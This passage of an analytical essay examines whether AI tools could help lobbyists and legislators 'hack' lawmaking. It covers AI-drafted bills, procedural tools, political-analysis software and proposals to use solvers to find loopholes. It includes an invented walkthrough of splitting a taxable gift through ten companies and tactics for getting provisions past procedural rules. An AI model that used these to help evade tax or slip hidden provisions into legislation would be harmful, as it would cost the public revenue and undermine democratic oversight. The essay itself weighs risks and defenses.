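The United States has 50 state legislatures where a hack could be tried, and some are short of staff. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of state bills in which the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists. In *Lobbyists fueled by AI will hack the lawmaking process for hidden interests* (The Washington Times, 2023), they warned that AI could help a lobbyist who now concentrates on one state to work in many. A campaign for a state legislative seat costs tens of thousands of dollars on average, so one donor can have a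 lot of influence.

In the closest thing to a test, researchers used a text-generating program to submit 1,000 comments on a Medicaid proposal to a federal agency. Officials accepted them as coming from real people, as Schneier recounted in 2021. The researchers then had the comments withdrawn, so the experiment didn't show whether machine-written text could change a decision. Unlike a public comment, an amendment also needs a legislator to offer it.

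### Reputation, opposition and access

Defenders of the first premise can reply that failed attempts damage a lobbyist's reputation. This is plausible, since she depends on the same few offices every year, but there is little direct evidence of how much damage they do.

Evidence that exposed tricks provoke opposition is easier to find, though the opposition often isn't enough to stop them. Kevin Kiley turned against the calendar-day clause when it came back, but the House had first adopted it despite a public warning. Schneier's example of a known loophole that survives is carried interest, which lets investment managers pay the lower tax rate for capital gains on much of their income. Several administrations have tried to close it.

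The best-supported reply is that access and money remain scarce. Camp and colleagues found that the same briefing had a detectable effect when it came from a legislative staffer but not from a lobbyist. AI companies also pay for connections, although they have the most advanced software. *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI took on former senator Laphonza Butler as a consultant and registered former representative Cheri Bustos as a lobbyist. (They may also value these people's knowledge of Congress, which an AI system might partly replace.)

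But scarce access mainly stops outsiders, such as someone with a chatbot but no contacts in the legislature. An established lobbying firm already has the contacts and could use the chatbot to find more things to ask for. So the reply doesn't successfully defend the first premise. Someone on the team has to predict people, at least roughly, but it needn't be the AI.

### AI in drafting offices

Congressional staff and outside organisations increasingly ask Claude or ChatGPT to write bill text, according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (2026), a Swedish account of reporting by Politico. The text then goes to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn policy ideas into formal law. A person who has advised the office's staff on the technology said that the staff often spend longer repairing an AI draft than they would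 writing the bill themselves. This is one informed person's impression and is not based on a measurement.

The office's head, Warren Burke, reported that requests rose by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Both years were the first of a new Congress, so the comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said models struggle to determine whether a sum of money should legally be tax relief, a deduction, an exemption or a grant. A $1,000 grant is worth $1,000, but a $1,000 deduction saves a person taxed at 22 per cent only $220. A model may also define "state" as the 50 states alone, which could exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a federal programme.

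The second error resembles the narrowed definitions that lawyers planted in the Legal Zero-Days puzzles, except that nobody intends it. Such accidental errors could help a legislative hacker by taking up the time of the lawyers most likely to notice a planted clause. If somebody did find the clause, the sponsor could believably blame the software. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican House member, published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded:". Luna said her staff had used AI to correct a draft and hadn't edited the result.

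The Republican Study Committee, a group of House Republicans, has built a tool that is closer to hacking. Its Byrd Bot helps check whether bills comply with the Senate's Byrd rule. Some budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the threat of a filibuster, and the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions from them that have little to do with the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule. A drafter could try several wordings of a policy on the bot until one looked enough like a budget measure to survive. Staff would still decide what they wanted and judge whether they had the votes, while the bot would help them predict the parliamentarian's advice. The bot's value depends on how often it agrees with the parliamentarian, and Realtid gives no figure for that.

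Other official uses are more routine. Sanders and Schneier report that the Clerk of the House began using AI in 2024 to work out how new bills relate to existing law, and that Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to revise its administrative rules.

### AI in lobbying and campaigns

Lobbying firms have less reason to talk about their methods. In 2023 Sanders and Schneier told The Washington Times that they hadn't seen any firm use AI for microlegislation. By 2026 Schneier was confident that major investment banks were secretly using AI to search tax codes for loopholes, but he offered no evidence.

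Party staff have tried to automate some political judgement too. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), citing reporting by the Washington Sun, describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a member of House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries's staff built largely with Claude. It processed 114,647 social media posts over about six weeks, mostly from House members and journalists, and tracked the factions among House Democrats. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program recommended that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI instead of a bill. It also suggested that he avoid repeating the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

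This advice covered legislative tactics and the likely reactions of particular people, which a human would normally predict. Nobody has reported how accurate it was, and Jeffries's office said he hadn't known about the program and had never used its material. The program worked from public posts, so it would have missed whatever members told only each other.

Companies offer campaigns a different substitute for political judgement: simulated focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) explains that a campaign can question hundreds of synthetic voters of different ages, regions and religions without contacting a real one. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, told Karpas that his team had set out to find out whether such groups improve research. Peng and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that they do, since even the average answers of their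 digital twins were unreliable.

A campaign can also use AI to ask real voters what they think. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages before the midterm elections, which led to over 35,000 conversations with its chatbots. By the firm's figures, roughly one message in 85 started a conversation, and people who chat with a campaign's bot are unlikely to be typical voters. Still, 35,000 real conversations may well be a better guide to opinion than any number of simulated ones. The method wouldn't transfer easily to a legislature, which has only a few hundred members, who would soon tell each other what they had been asked.

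In none of these cases has anyone credibly traced an enacted provision to a manoeuvre devised by an AI. The nearest is an ordinance about stolen water meters that Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed in 2023. Sanders and Schneier call it the first known AI-written law. ChatGPT wrote the text, and the councillors who voted for it didn't know that. But a councillor had chosen the ordinance's aim, and the aim wasn't hidden, so the AI had devised no trick. The lack of a clearer example is only weak evidence that none exists, because a lobbyist who used AI to find a successful hack would want to keep it secret.

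### Schneier and Shapiro in 2026

Schneier returned to the subject in May 2026 in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay about a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla had used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier argued that the same abilities almost certainly apply to other complex systems of rules, and that AIs should be equally effective at finding new tax loopholes. He conceded that many of their ideas won't work, but said that attorneys and accountants can "verify, and then justify" the ones that do.

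In 2021 he already expected AIs to find thousands of flaws in tax codes, banking regulations and political processes "eventually". The main change is that he now expects it soon. Commenting on the German findings in November, he said this kind of hacking is "definitely something that's coming".

The comparison with software is weak because checking a loophole is slower and less certain. Mozilla's engineers can run the browser and see whether an attack works, but an accountant can give only a professional opinion on a loophole until a tax authority or a court decides. A model therefore gets much less feedback to learn from.

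In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro proposes a more formal kind of search, based on theorem provers and model checkers, which use mathematical logic to verify software. Microsoft used a model checker to find faults in device drivers, which had been one cause of Windows crashes. Shapiro argues that similar programs, called solvers, can search contracts and tax law for loopholes. In a passage quoted in Dog Shirt Daily's *Today's Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time*, he says they can combine rules hundreds of pages apart, including combinations that no lawyer has thought to explore.

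Here is an invented example. A law taxes any gift above $10,000 from one person to another, and a woman wants to give her son $100,000 tax-free. The solver looks for gifts x₁, …, xₙ, each from a different person, such that

xᵢ ≤ 10,000 for every i, and x₁ + … + xₙ = 100,000

With only one giver, there is no solution. But a definition elsewhere in the law counts a company as a person, and paying money into one's own company isn't a gift. The solver therefore finds that the mother can set up ten companies, each of which gives her son $10,000. If lawmakers then add a rule that treats all her companies as one person, the solver can prove that the new problem has no solution.

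Such a proof covers only the rules and moves that somebody has put into the model. If the model leaves out loans, for example, the mother could still lend her son the money and never ask for it back. Schneier's 2021 condition, that somebody must first put the rules into a form the computer can handle, therefore applies fully to a solver. A language model could help translate the law into logic, but any mistake in the translation would undermine the proof.

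A solver could work on parliamentary procedure in the same way. Given the deadline in calendar days and the House's power to change how it counts them, the solver might find that the leaders could avoid a vote on tariffs by passing a resolution that redefines the days, if they had a majority for it. Its output wouldn't show whether they had that majority, but the party's whips could tell them. The 2021 argument overlooks this division of labour.

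Neither Schneier's May essay nor Shapiro's proposal depends on simulating people. But their main examples are loopholes in existing rules, which Schneier had always expected machines to find before they hacked legislatures. The two essays therefore weaken the idea that machine-made legal hacks in general are far off, but they don't show that an AI system can get a new provision through a parliament.

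### Checking bills before they pass

Legislatures can use the same tools. According to an interview summary in *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, Shapiro thinks this dual use is inevitable because a system that helps people comply with the law can also help them exploit it. Ringe and Folkerts suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI to make legislation harder to exploit.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed a system called Shelter Check that would look for tax-avoidance strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could block them first. They warned that if large accounting or law firms developed the technology before the government, the government could lose a huge amount of revenue without noticing. Simpler checks may also help. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that repeatedly lists the same types of disaster but omits one of them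 in one place, which an AI reviewer could easily catch.

A reviewer of this kind would be most useful for catching accidental loopholes, because a lobbyist with access to the same software could test her amendments on it and submit only those it failed to flag. Sanders and Schneier also suggested stronger disclosure rules for lobbyists and software that looks for unusual lobbying spending connected with particular amendments, neither of which depends on reading the text alone.

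Procedural rules can make hidden provisions harder to pass. Most American states limit each bill to a single subject, which should block unrelated riders, though courts often interpret "subject" broadly. The limit wouldn't stop microlegislation on the bill's own subject, such as a tax break for one industry in a tax bill.

A waiting period gives people time to read a bill. California's constitution generally requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before the legislature passes it. With AI review, three days may be enough to examine a bill that staff could not finish reading by themselves. The US House has a similar rule, but the majority can waive it in the same kind of resolution that contained the calendar-day clause. A waiting period also does not stop a hack that legislators understand and vote for anyway.

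### Why laws take longer to patch than software

A software company can often repair a flaw within days because it controls the code. Schneier points out that countries generally take years to amend their tax codes, and that lobbyists press legislators not to. The people a loophole enriches can spend money defending it, and they only need to block a repair bill at one stage. If AI makes loopholes much easier to find but the repair process doesn't change, more of them will be open at any one time. *can we rely on law* is more optimistic and argues that the law can keep up even with "superhuman loophole discovery", as long as institutions adapt in advance.

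Courts may get faster at changing the law, at least in some fields. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will make lawsuits cheaper and settlements therefore less common. Suppose the buyer of a faulty van thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of winning $10,000 in court, while the seller puts the buyer's chance at 40 per cent.

| Each side's legal costs | Least the buyer will accept | Most the seller will pay | Can they settle? |
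|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| $500 | $5,500 | $4,500 | No |

More trials would give judges more opportunities to revise precedents. Thompson expects the clearest effect in tort law, which covers wrongs such as defamation, because the parties rarely have a contract that settles the matter in advance. He adds that overloaded courts might cancel the effect by raising their fees.

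Faster courts would help less against hacks of legislative procedure, because judges usually let a chamber run its own proceedings. Only the members can then fix the rule, and the majority that benefits from a hack does not want to. The House never fixed the weakness behind the calendar-day clause, so a later majority could use the same device.
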